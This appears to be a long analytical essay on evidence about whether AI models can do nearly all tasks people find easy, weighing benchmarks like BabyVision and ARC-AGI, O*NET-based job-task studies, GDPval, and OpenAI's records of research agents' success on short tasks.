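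In the question about the bins, Gemini 3 Pro Preview swapped two lines where they crossed. Chen and colleagues think that models turn pictures into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact shape of a line or contour. People follow the line with their eyes. This explanation fits many of the errors, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Six months later, most of the gap had closed. The July 2026 launch page for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. Here the models could write and run Python code, which lets them enlarge part of a picture or measure it pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues don't describe giving the models such tools in January, so they may explain some of the improvement. On ZeroBench, another visual test on the same page, Claude Fable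 5's score doubled from 23% to 46% with Python.

Claude Fable 5 scores 90.5%, so it gets about 37 of the 388 questions wrong, compared with about 23 for the average adult. Even if it fails every question that adults tend to fail, it also fails about 14 that adults tend to get right. Those 14 are 3.6% of the test, too many to claim that it can answer 99% of the questions that adults get right. Moonshot also ran the tests itself, and several of its researchers helped to create BabyVision.

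### When nobody can find another failure

In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet argued that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. No single test can show that this criterion has been met. A model that passes ARC-AGI-3 has closed only one gap, and the ARC Prize Foundation describes the distance between AI and people as a moving target that needs new tests.

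Searching by this criterion can find rare kinds of failure that random sampling would usually miss. Someone who suspects that models are bad at following tangled lines can draw a few and test models on them in an afternoon. But such a search doesn't show how much a failure matters. For example, few office jobs involve playing games with unknown rules on a coloured grid.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that a model has none if the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose someone thinks there's a 50% chance that a model has no failures left on quick tasks, and a team then searches and finds none. If the team had an 80% chance of finding a failure in a model that has some, the person should now be 83% confident that there are none. If the team had a 20% chance, the person should be only 56% confident.

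Nobody knows these chances. One could estimate them by giving the searchers an older model with known weaknesses and counting how many they find, much as software testers sometimes plant bugs to check their own methods. But this would only measure how well people find the kinds of failure that someone has already found. The search may also be narrow in ways that nobody notices. ARC-AGI's designers look for puzzles that a computer can score and that need no language, so if they found no new ones that models fail, that would be little evidence that models can judge, for example, whether a colleague is annoyed.

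The effort needed to find easy tasks that models fail is weaker evidence, but it can be observed. The foundation began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. Within about 16 months, Claude Opus 5 had passed 90%. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio, tested 414 candidate games on people, and kept 135. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the semi-private ones within six months. This suggests that failures on well-defined, self-contained puzzles are becoming harder to find and are disappearing sooner.

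ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people don't find those easy, so such tests may reveal a lot about the limits of AI but little about Chollet's original criterion. If ARC Prize then published no new tasks that people find easy and AI fails, that would show only that the foundation had stopped looking for them.

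### Do errors avoid easy questions?

A deliberate search finds individual easy tasks that a model fails, but it doesn't show whether the model's errors become rare as tasks get easier for people. If they did, users could at least trust the model below some level of difficulty. Researchers use the term "difficulty concordance" for the degree to which a model's errors fall on the tasks that people find hard.

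The best-known study of easy tasks that models fail is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (Nature, 2024). They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and converting information between formats. They estimated how hard each question is for people using measures such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and calibrated the estimates with human judgments.

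The models did better on questions that people find easier, but Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which a model stopped making errors. Larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, improved a lot on hard questions but still made errors on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues also asked the same questions in different wordings. The newer models were less sensitive to the wording, but it still mattered for some questions at every level of difficulty.

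Those models are all several generations old, so their error rates don't apply to current ones, but the pattern has persisted. METR's March 2026 analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 found occasional failures on software tasks that should have been very easy for it. BabyVision shows the same pattern much more strongly, because its results can be sorted by how well adults did on each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
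|---|---|---|
| Following a line in a drawing | 100% | 83.3% |
| Completing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% |
| Picking out the correct unfolded cube | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged about 55% on the nine kinds of question where adults scored 100%, and about 47% on the other 13. Across all 22 kinds, the correlation between the adults' scores and the model's is about 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few kinds. A user who knew only that adults always get a certain kind of question right could infer very little about whether this model would.

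This comparison is limited because adults did well on nearly every kind of question, leaving little variation in difficulty to compare with the model's errors. Some kinds also have fewer than 20 questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is also no longer among the best models on this test. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% and made far fewer errors, but Moonshot published only its total score, so it isn't clear whether those errors fall on the questions adults find hardest.

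Changing the rules of a game is a stricter test than changing the wording of a question. The Decoder describes two games from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one, built from common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In the other, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. This fits the idea that what is easy for a model depends partly on what it has seen before, but it is only one pair of games, and the less familiar one may also be harder for people.

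### Why the gaps close so quickly

Models went from poor to near-human scores on ARC-AGI-3 and BabyVision in about half a year. One explanation is that models are becoming more capable in general, which also closes gaps like these. Another is that developers train their models on tasks similar to the published failures, while unpublished failures remain. The scores on the published tests would look the same either way, but only general improvement would bring the broad claim about tasks people find easy closer to being true.

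Claude Opus 5's results give some support to the idea of targeted fixes. The model scored about 20 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but improved far less on Witness, which is private, where it was statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, although there is no evidence that the company trained on the test's actual games. Ning says he would expect this pattern from training on data for this kind of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

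The gains may also be unequal because scores rise more evenly on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 gives no points for a level the model can't finish, and models that understand a game tend to play it about as efficiently as people. A fairly small improvement in understanding can therefore cause a very large jump in the score.

Moonshot's launch page contains a similar contrast. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on the public BabyVision but 57.2% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual perception, which isn't public. The best of the five models with reported PerceptionBench results scored 59.7%. This is what one would expect if developers had fixed the published failures and left others alone. But Moonshot gives no human score for PerceptionBench, so its questions may just be harder. Moonshot also doesn't report using Python for that test.

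The harness results point towards general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.8% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 without any new training, because two general settings let it keep its reasoning, so training on the benchmark's games can't explain the increase. Some of the apparent gap in March may not have been a gap in what models could work out. The private games are also deliberately different from the public ones, with rules that mostly don't appear in the public games, so a developer who trained only on close copies of the public games shouldn't expect to do well on the private ones.

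In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation combines the two explanations. It argues that models can now automate a kind of task if they have enough knowledge of the field and a computer can check the answers during training. Companies will therefore automate one kind of task after another, starting with the most profitable. On this view, models do come to handle more kinds of task, partly because companies train them on published failures. Models would improve last on quick tasks that are hard to check or that nobody would pay to automate, which are also the tasks least likely to appear in a test.

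A fairer comparison would need two sets of human-easy tasks, made in the same way and equally hard for people. Researchers would publish one set and keep the other secret, including its format, until the next generation of models is finished. If models improve equally on both sets, their abilities have grown beyond the published tasks, but if they improve mainly on the published set, developers have been fixing the failures they could see there. ARC-AGI-3's private games don't fully meet this standard, because anyone can practise the format on the public games.

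## Samples drawn from lists of jobs

Evaluators can also draw tasks from an official list of work tasks, instead of inventing, collecting or searching for them as in the samples discussed so far. They usually use O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes occupations by the tasks they involve. For example, one task listed for restaurant work is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes."

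An evaluator who uses O\*NET can define a population of tasks and count it. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), the edition released in 2025 contains 18,797 tasks, of which 17,951 are rated for importance to the job. O\*NET also rates how often workers do each task, which gives evaluators a basis for weighting the tasks.

But nobody can test a model on an entry like the one about restaurant checks. Someone has to decide which entries suit a language model, turn them into specific requests, and judge the answers. Each step makes some tasks more likely than others to enter the sample.

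### From 18,786 tasks to 6,648

The broadest study of this kind is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It covers 60,845 gradings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models answered 12,078 written requests based on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. The table shows how the researchers got those tasks from a slightly older edition of O\*NET.

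| Stage | Tasks left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete O\*NET list | 18,786 | US Department of Labor |
| A text-only model should save a worker more than 10% of the time | 11,768 | GPT-4 |
| The task can be turned into valid written requests | 11,536 | GPT-5 |
| Workers had graded answers by July 2026 | 6,648 | Workers' choices and the progress of the survey |

The GPT-4 filter removed 37% of the list, including work that is mainly physical. Leaving out tasks that no text model could do is reasonable, but this selects tasks by how useful a language model is expected to be, which probably creates the positive correlation that leads to error under Meng's formula. Even a model that passed every remaining task could fail up to 39% of O\*NET's tasks, counting each task equally.

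GPT-5 then wrote six requests for each task, each of up to about 150 words. It also checked that each request needed only a text answer, contained all the necessary information and represented a meaningful part of the O\*NET task. These requirements favor the parts of a job that can be described in a paragraph. For the task of helping students outside class, one request is for an outline of a 30-minute video call with a dyslexic student whose essay is due the next day, but a good outline doesn't show that the model could run the call.

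The graders were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each chose a task from a list for their occupation and either confirmed that the request was realistic and representative or received a different one. They then graded answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Because graders chose their own tasks and 42% of the pool had not yet been graded, the 6,648 tasks are not a random sample even of the pool.

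### How often workers accepted the answers

Workers graded each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. An answer passed if it scored 7 or more, meaning it was usable without edits. 60% of answers passed, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These averages include small and old models.

For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

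log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ t + 0.411 r

Here t is the worker's estimate of the task's length in minutes, and r is the model's release date in years since January 2023. For models from the third quarter of 2025, such as GPT-5, the curve gives a pass rate of about 71% on 90-minute tasks, 78% on six-minute tasks and 82% on one-minute tasks.

The figures for the shortest tasks rest on little or no data. Half the tasks took at least 2¾ hours, and only about 1% (roughly 120 requests) took less than six minutes. The 82% figure for one-minute tasks is therefore mostly an extrapolation. These models are also more than a year old. If the trend has continued, the best models of October 2026 would pass about 85% of six-minute tasks.

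In a preliminary version of the study, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that failure rates halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years. They also estimated that the length of task models could complete with 70% success had risen from one minute to one hour between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. But the shortest tasks in that version took about ten minutes, so the one-minute estimate was outside the range of the data.

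The July revision has more than three times as many gradings, drops the claim about one minute and one hour, and puts the halving time at 2.2 to 2.8 years. Its curve implies that the length at 70% success rose from about three minutes to about two and a half hours over the same period. These lengths differ so much between versions partly because the curve is nearly flat, so a small difference in the pass rate changes them a lot. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a given length.

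If progress continues at the same pace, they project success rates of 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Even these rates would fall short of 99% coverage.

### The same horizon with different slopes

In METR's formula, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, halving a task's length raises the odds of success by about 82%. On the O\*NET tasks, halving the length raises the odds by only about 10%, so β is about 0.09.

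Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data to compare it with their own. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08 on METR's tasks, compared with 0.27 across all the models in their own study. The refit seems to combine models of very different ability, which flattens the curve. For a single model with a β of 0.6, the same increase lowers the log-odds by about 2.

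Two hypothetical models show why the slope matters for short tasks. Both have a 50% horizon of 256 minutes, a little over four hours.

| Task length | Steep curve (β = 0.6) | Flat curve (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 minutes | 23% | 45% |
| 256 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 77% | 55% |
| 16 minutes | 92% | 60% |
| 4 minutes | 97% | 65% |
| 1 minute | 99% | 69% |

Although the two models have the same horizon, the one with the flat curve is better at very long tasks but fails 35% of four-minute tasks, while the other fails 3%.

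In the O\*NET results, for example, the curve for the best models of late 2025 implies a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, far longer than nearly all the tasks in the data. GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks was between two and four hours, depending on the version of the suite. Yet the models with the 1,400-hour horizon failed more than a fifth of six-minute tasks.

The contrast is larger at higher success rates. Going from 50% to 80% success divides the task length by about four on METR's tasks, but by about 30,000 on the O\*NET curve. That curve reaches 99% success only at six billionths of a second, which is shorter than any real task, so shortening these tasks would do very little to make models reliable at them. METR would probably have excluded this data from its comparison of domains because the link between length and success is so weak.

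### Is the curve really that flat?

Mertens and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but removing the shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope. Fitting a separate curve to each model in their own study didn't produce slopes like METR's either. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the difference, since about 90% of the O\*NET tasks take half an hour or more.

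The researchers favor the explanation that METR's tasks have well-defined solutions, such as fixing a particular bug, while much office work is open-ended. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because the drop per tenfold increase in task length in computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, about the same as in the study as a whole. In half of the 22 occupation groups, including law and food preparation, the researchers couldn't distinguish the drop from zero.

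Errors in the task lengths could also flatten the curve. Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. Instead, the worker who graded the answers estimated how long each task would take, nearly always after seeing the answers. If some six-minute and hour-long tasks were mistaken for each other, the two groups would look more alike than they are. The researchers calculated that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope like METR's. They considered this implausible, although the times of METR's contractors and maintainers differed by about that much or more.

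Errors in the grades are harder to rule out. Almost every answer has a grade from only one worker, so the study can't show how often two workers would agree. The best available comparison is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, in which experts comparing the same two pieces of work agreed about 71% of the time. Two graders would agree about that often if each independently made errors 18% of the time.

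Unlike random measurement errors, grading errors don't cancel out in a pass rate. If nearly every answer is good, graders have many more chances to reject a good answer than to accept a bad one. Suppose the O\*NET workers wrongly rejected 18% of good answers and wrongly accepted 18% of bad ones. The true success rate on six-minute tasks would then be 94% instead of 78%, and the curve between six minutes and an hour and a half would be about three times as steep. Together with errors in the task lengths, such grading errors might account for much of the difference from METR's results.

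Some evidence counts against this explanation. The researchers used four attention checks and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. Workers who passed every check produced almost exactly the same slope as those who failed one, which suggests that careless grading isn't the cause. But careful workers can still disagree about what a manager would accept. The 18% is also only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two documents may be harder than deciding whether one is usable.

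A failed answer in this study may also have been nearly good enough, since a score of 6 means that the answer needs only minor edits. The pass standard is strict, and without human answers for comparison, it isn't clear how often experienced workers would meet it. Mixing workers' own answers with the models' and having a second worker grade them all would show this, as well as which of the tasks are human-easy.

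### Requests written by a model

Because GPT-5 wrote the requests, they may not resemble ordinary work. It was told to write a scenario "testing the respondent's advanced knowledge and practical expertise". For the restaurant task, it described a table of five guests with three separate checks, different tax rates for food and alcohol, a happy-hour discount, a free plate of nachos, a gift card and a shared portion of calamari. A worker estimated that this would take five minutes. In one of the poor answers, the model charged $6 instead of $3 for each half of the calamari.

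That is a real mistake on a quick task, but most restaurant bills are simpler. If GPT-5 added complications like these to many of its requests, the pass rate would understate success on ordinary versions of the same tasks. A worker confirmed that each request was realistic and representative. This check is useful, but someone who sees a single request may accept an unusual case because such cases do happen.

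The requests are easier than real work in another way, because they contain all the information the model needs. To test how much this can matter, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. Complicated requests and complete information therefore bias the result in opposite directions, and the study can't show which effect is larger. GPT-5 also wrote and checked the requests it answered, which may have helped it.

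### GDPval and longer work

GDPval avoids some of these problems because professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work. OpenAI also chose the occupations by an explicit rule. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is at least 60% digital. It estimated the digital share by using GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O\*NET tasks and weighting them by O\*NET's ratings. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations.

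This frame is clear, but it contains very few quick tasks. The median task takes four hours and the shortest takes 15 minutes. During quality control, OpenAI's models flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as "5 minutes of work", although the experts made the final decision. A test designed this way can't provide direct evidence about four-minute tasks.

Its main score also measures how a model's work compares with a professional's, so a model can lose without failing the task. Experts compared the two without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on a subset of 220 tasks. Models did best on tasks under two hours. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of these losses as bad or catastrophic.

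### Work that is not on the list

The O\*NET study can support a claim about a named population, GPT-5's written versions of text-based job tasks, so it is more informative than a score on tasks with no defined source. Workers accepted about three-fifths of all the answers, and somewhat more from the best models. This is evidence against the models of 2025 being able to do nearly all of these tasks, unless grading errors were much more common than GDPval suggests. Even allowing for the 18% error rate, those models would have failed about 6% of six-minute tasks.

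The result doesn't cover work that needs hands, eyes or a conversation. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks language models can't do. Other benchmarks also leave out much of this work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 broad work activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. Even a matched benchmark may barely test the activity. The 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

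*JobBench* (2026) uses O\*NET differently, drawing on workers' answers about which tasks they would like to delegate to AI. This is a good way to find useful applications, but it can leave out easy tasks that people prefer to do themselves.

O\*NET also covers only paid occupations, so it doesn't include finding a lost key or working out which bin a carton goes in. Most of its entries are too broad to describe a quick task. Creating a project status presentation is one entry, and a worker estimated that GPT-5's version of it would take four hours. Those four hours include many short tasks, such as finding last month's budget or checking which of two figures is current, but O\*NET doesn't list them separately. To sample them, an evaluator would first have to ask workers to divide each entry into the quick tasks it contains, then draw from that much longer list.

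## Records of real work

A company whose staff use AI agents (models that can run code and operate other software) can record each request and how it turned out. Such a record can include the quick tasks that O\*NET's entries are too broad to list. It also weights tasks by frequency, because a request that staff make fifty times a week appears fifty times.

To use the record as a test, someone has to divide it into tasks, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and decide whether the agent finished it alone. Usually nobody times a person on the same task, since people hand tasks over to avoid doing them. The sample can also include only tasks that people chose to delegate.

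### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives detailed results of this kind for tasks from the company's own research organisation between January and July. An AI agent that sorts the records (an "agentic classifier") helped determine whether coding agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It counted everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

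OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect a claim about nearly all tasks. If agents succeeded on 86% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a tenth of all tasks had an unclear outcome, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 77% to 87%.

The agents' success rates generally rose over the seven months, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one intervention by a person.

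A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It gives success rates for agents working on their own in two bands of task length. Each band covers one doubling of length, so the change in log-odds between them is an estimate of β, the steepness in METR's formula. The estimate was about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October, close to the 0.6 typical of METR's tasks and far above the 0.09 in the O\*NET study. The last two columns of the table extend each month's curve to shorter tasks.

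| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied length at 50% success | Implied length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied task length at 50% success more than doubled, while the length at 80% success hardly changed. These estimates are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more, and rounding in the published percentages alone could move the 80% lengths by about four minutes either way, so we can't conclude that the 80% length stayed the same. But the estimates show that a large improvement on long tasks is compatible with almost none on short ones.

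### Tasks under 15 minutes

The September report charted success by task length. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam read the values for short tasks from that chart. Naam is a futurist and novelist who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively. By his reading, agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, both over the whole seven months and in July.

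OpenAI's agents completed about 80% of 15-minute tasks without help. This is the most relevant figure in the data for the broad claim, and it is well below 99%. It is also lower than METR's results would suggest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For a model with a six-hour horizon, METR's formula with a β of 0.6 predicts 94% success on 15-minute tasks. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help more than three times as often as that formula predicts.

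The other 14% of tasks under 15 minutes weren't all failures, because an agent completed some of them after a person stepped in. That person may have corrected a serious mistake or just answered a sensible question. Without repeated runs of the same requests, it also isn't clear which failures were only occasional slips.

Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Naam estimates that success at Google falls to 80% on tasks of around nine minutes. For OpenAI's newer data he gives 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. With a β of 0.6, these lengths imply success rates on four-minute tasks of about 89% at Google and 93% at OpenAI.

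The two companies have different models, staff and internal software, so their similar results are some evidence that OpenAI's aren't a quirk of one workplace. The evidence would be stronger if the methods were independent too, but Google's chart came after OpenAI's and looks very similar, so the two charts may have the same weaknesses.

### How much the kind of work matters

In the November report, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, also reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models.

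These rates combine tasks of different lengths, so length may explain some of the spread. For length to explain all of it, the serving-code tasks would have to be about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks with a β of 0.6, and nearly 40 times as long with October's β of roughly 0.5. If the typical monitoring task took a person 15 minutes, the typical serving-code task would have to take between four and ten hours.

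Monitoring a training run may take a person longer than launching one. It could take hours, although each check is easy, much like typing out the clerk's ledger. An expert may need only a few minutes to launch a run, but a single wrong setting can spoil it. If monitoring does take longer, sorting these tasks by human time would put them in the wrong order for predicting what agents can do.

Success rates differ less between broader categories. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Averaging over a wide category hides some of the variation within it, and the 86% success rate for tasks under 15 minutes may hide just as much.

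The agents can still be useful. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A tool can be worth that much even if it fails many tasks, as long as people can spot the failures and finish the work themselves.

### Do the tests and the records really disagree?

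Naam argues that charts like METR's are "badly misleading about the current capabilities of AI". He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times the real task length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. These estimates are indirect. They use a rule of thumb to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon.

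The gap is smaller if we use a horizon that METR has measured. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as three hours in one of his two posts and four hours in the other, which is 11 to 15 times OpenAI's adjusted 16 minutes. These ratios compare one company's model with another company's staff and tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

Much of the remaining gap could arise because the two sides time different people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* bases its task lengths on people without "task-specific context". Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times faster, but considers this too small to explain his gaps.

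In METR's experiment with its own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take an outsider between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. METR's figure of three or four hours for Mythos Preview falls within that range, so the difference between insiders and outsiders might be enough to explain the gap. For Google's nine minutes, the range would be 45 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes.

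This conversion works only if the companies estimated how long their own staff would take. OpenAI describes its task lengths as the time "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher who knows the project or a competent engineer who has never seen it. If it means the engineer, the lengths are already on roughly the same scale as METR's, and most of the gap is real. Timing both kinds of people on a few dozen of these tasks would settle which one the estimates describe.

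The failures still matter for the claim about tasks people find easy, despite the difference in units. A job that takes a Google engineer nine minutes is quick for a suitably skilled person, even if an outsider would need an hour.

Selective delegation is harder to correct for. An office that stopped asking Model A to read clocks would record a 100% success rate for the model. If OpenAI's researchers avoid requests that they expect to fail, agents would have a lower success rate across all quick tasks than across those in the record.

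But selection can also make agents look worse. Writing the request for a two-minute task may take as long as doing it, so researchers may hand over only the more awkward short tasks. As they come to trust agents, they may also delegate harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could measure the overall effect of selection by giving agents a random sample of the quick tasks that researchers did themselves.

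OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% may also partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks people delegate, as the company warned, according to iXBT. The September report supports this possibility. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November.

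Suppose, as an invented example, that agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of all other tasks, and that neither rate changes. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of all tasks, overall success rises from 35% to 50%. OpenAI's data measures the mix by volume of text rather than number of tasks, so it can't show how much of the real increase comes from a change in the mix.

Ambiguous and impossible requests lower the measured success rate here, as label noise does in a test suite. For agents to have succeeded on 99% of the sound requests under 15 minutes, about 13% of all requests under 15 minutes would have to be impossible to complete as written. That seems high for quick tasks from experts, though it is possible. After Naam adjusted for such problems, the 80% length was still 16 minutes.

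Ambiguous requests are also a normal part of work, and a good assistant asks what they mean before doing the job. If a reply to such a question counts as an intervention, an agent that asks loses credit under a strict measure of unaided success, while one that guesses correctly gets full credit. That is reasonable when measuring autonomy, but an office that only wants the work done would count both as successes.

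Finally, the lengths are estimates, so some tasks are in the wrong group. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in the shortest group really take about an hour, and agents complete 60% of those. The success rate on the tasks that do take less than 15 minutes would then be 92.5%, compared with 86% for the whole group. Errors can also make the group's success rate too high. If a classifier estimates a task's length after seeing the agent struggle with it, it may judge a quick task to be a long one, which would remove failures from the shortest group.

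These objections make the exact figures doubtful, and correcting for some of them could raise the 86% considerably. But it would reach 99% only if several of the corrections were large and upward. The records are therefore fairly strong evidence that agents in 2026, at least without help, fell short of completing nearly all of even the quick tasks their users chose to give them.

### Code that passes its tests

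The success rates also depend on what counts as finished. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents can produce work that looks complete but has mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower than the reported ones.

In August 2025, METR studied this problem by scoring the same code in two ways. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already written a solution and automated tests for each task. METR ran those tests on the model's code without showing them to the model. It then picked one run per task and had people judge whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. After excluding runs in which the model had found the maintainers' solution online, METR had 15 to review.

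The model passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 reviewed solutions was ready to use, including four that had passed all the tests. The model's own tests were inadequate in all four. Three of these four also had problems with documentation, three with formatting or similar conventions, and one with what the code was supposed to do. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per solution to fix these four, and at least 15 minutes for any of them.

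These tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and averaged 1.3 hours, so the result isn't direct evidence about tasks of a few minutes. The sample is also small. Finding no ready-to-use solutions among 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, and finding none among the 4 that passed the tests is compatible with a rate of up to 53% for such solutions. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and many other projects would accept rougher code. The people who estimated the repair times weren't the original developers, and METR describes their estimates as very rough.

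Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones may do better on both measures. But the comparison shows a problem with automatic scoring that a higher score wouldn't necessarily fix. A test script checks whether a function returns the right result, while a maintainer also wants clear documentation and code in the project's usual style. METR suggested that models could be improving equally fast on both kinds of goal, but from a lower level on the goals that are harder to check.

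Some of the remaining work was easy for people. Someone who knows the project can quickly add a missing paragraph of documentation or correct the formatting, and METR noted that each problem might be easy to fix if a person pointed it out. The model may have been able to do all of these jobs when asked, but it didn't identify them as part of the task. The projects are public and well documented, and METR believed that the model needed no private information.

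### An email that takes ten minutes

Email often depends on private information. In a 2025 post, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails if models can do hour-long tasks, since most emails take much less than an hour. The post examines messages its author had received and what had prevented a model from answering them.

One message was about a possible job. A model could write a polite reply in seconds, but it had no information about whether the author wanted the job or was free to talk about it. Another followed up on an earlier conversation about a project, which the model hadn't been part of. A third came from people interested in Epoch's kind of research, who wanted advice that depended on knowing what it is like to work there. The author could answer each message quickly by drawing on months or years of experience that the message didn't contain.

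Giving a model access to a calendar solves part of the first problem. The others are harder because much of the relevant information was never written down. Epoch pointed out that capturing it might mean regularly recording in-person conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems and require people to accept being recorded. Even then, a model would need to learn what kinds of opportunity the author likes and how the author prefers to write.

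A self-contained test item can't include this difficulty, because once the prompt states that the author is interested in the job and free on Thursday, only the writing is left. Lee similarly points out that in real workplaces, tasks are often connected, people's goals change along the way, and it may be unclear what needs doing.

If a model lacks the context for the email task, whether it has failed depends on what a person in the same position could do. A newly hired assistant who couldn't see the calendar or ask anyone couldn't answer the job email either, so a model's wrong guess wouldn't show that it is worse than a person at something people find easy. But if the assistant would look up the date in an old message, or ask one short question, and then write a good reply, a model with the same access that invents a date has failed.

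The choice also affects the length of the task. Suppose a reply takes the recipient three minutes, but an outsider would first have to spend two hours reading old messages. By METR's standard, this is a two-hour task. For a model with a six-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the formula predicts 98% success at three minutes and 72% at two hours. A reader who hears that models can do three-minute tasks will probably think of the recipient's three minutes and expect 98%.

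OpenAI's September report gives some evidence that access to context can make up for a lack of experience. Researchers there used to ask other teams for help with internal systems, and many of their questions would have made little sense to an outsider. Staff say that coding agents are now very good at solving such problems. The number of posts in one of the main support channels has fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has taken over the questions. Attendance dropped at several teams' regular help sessions, and one team stopped holding them.

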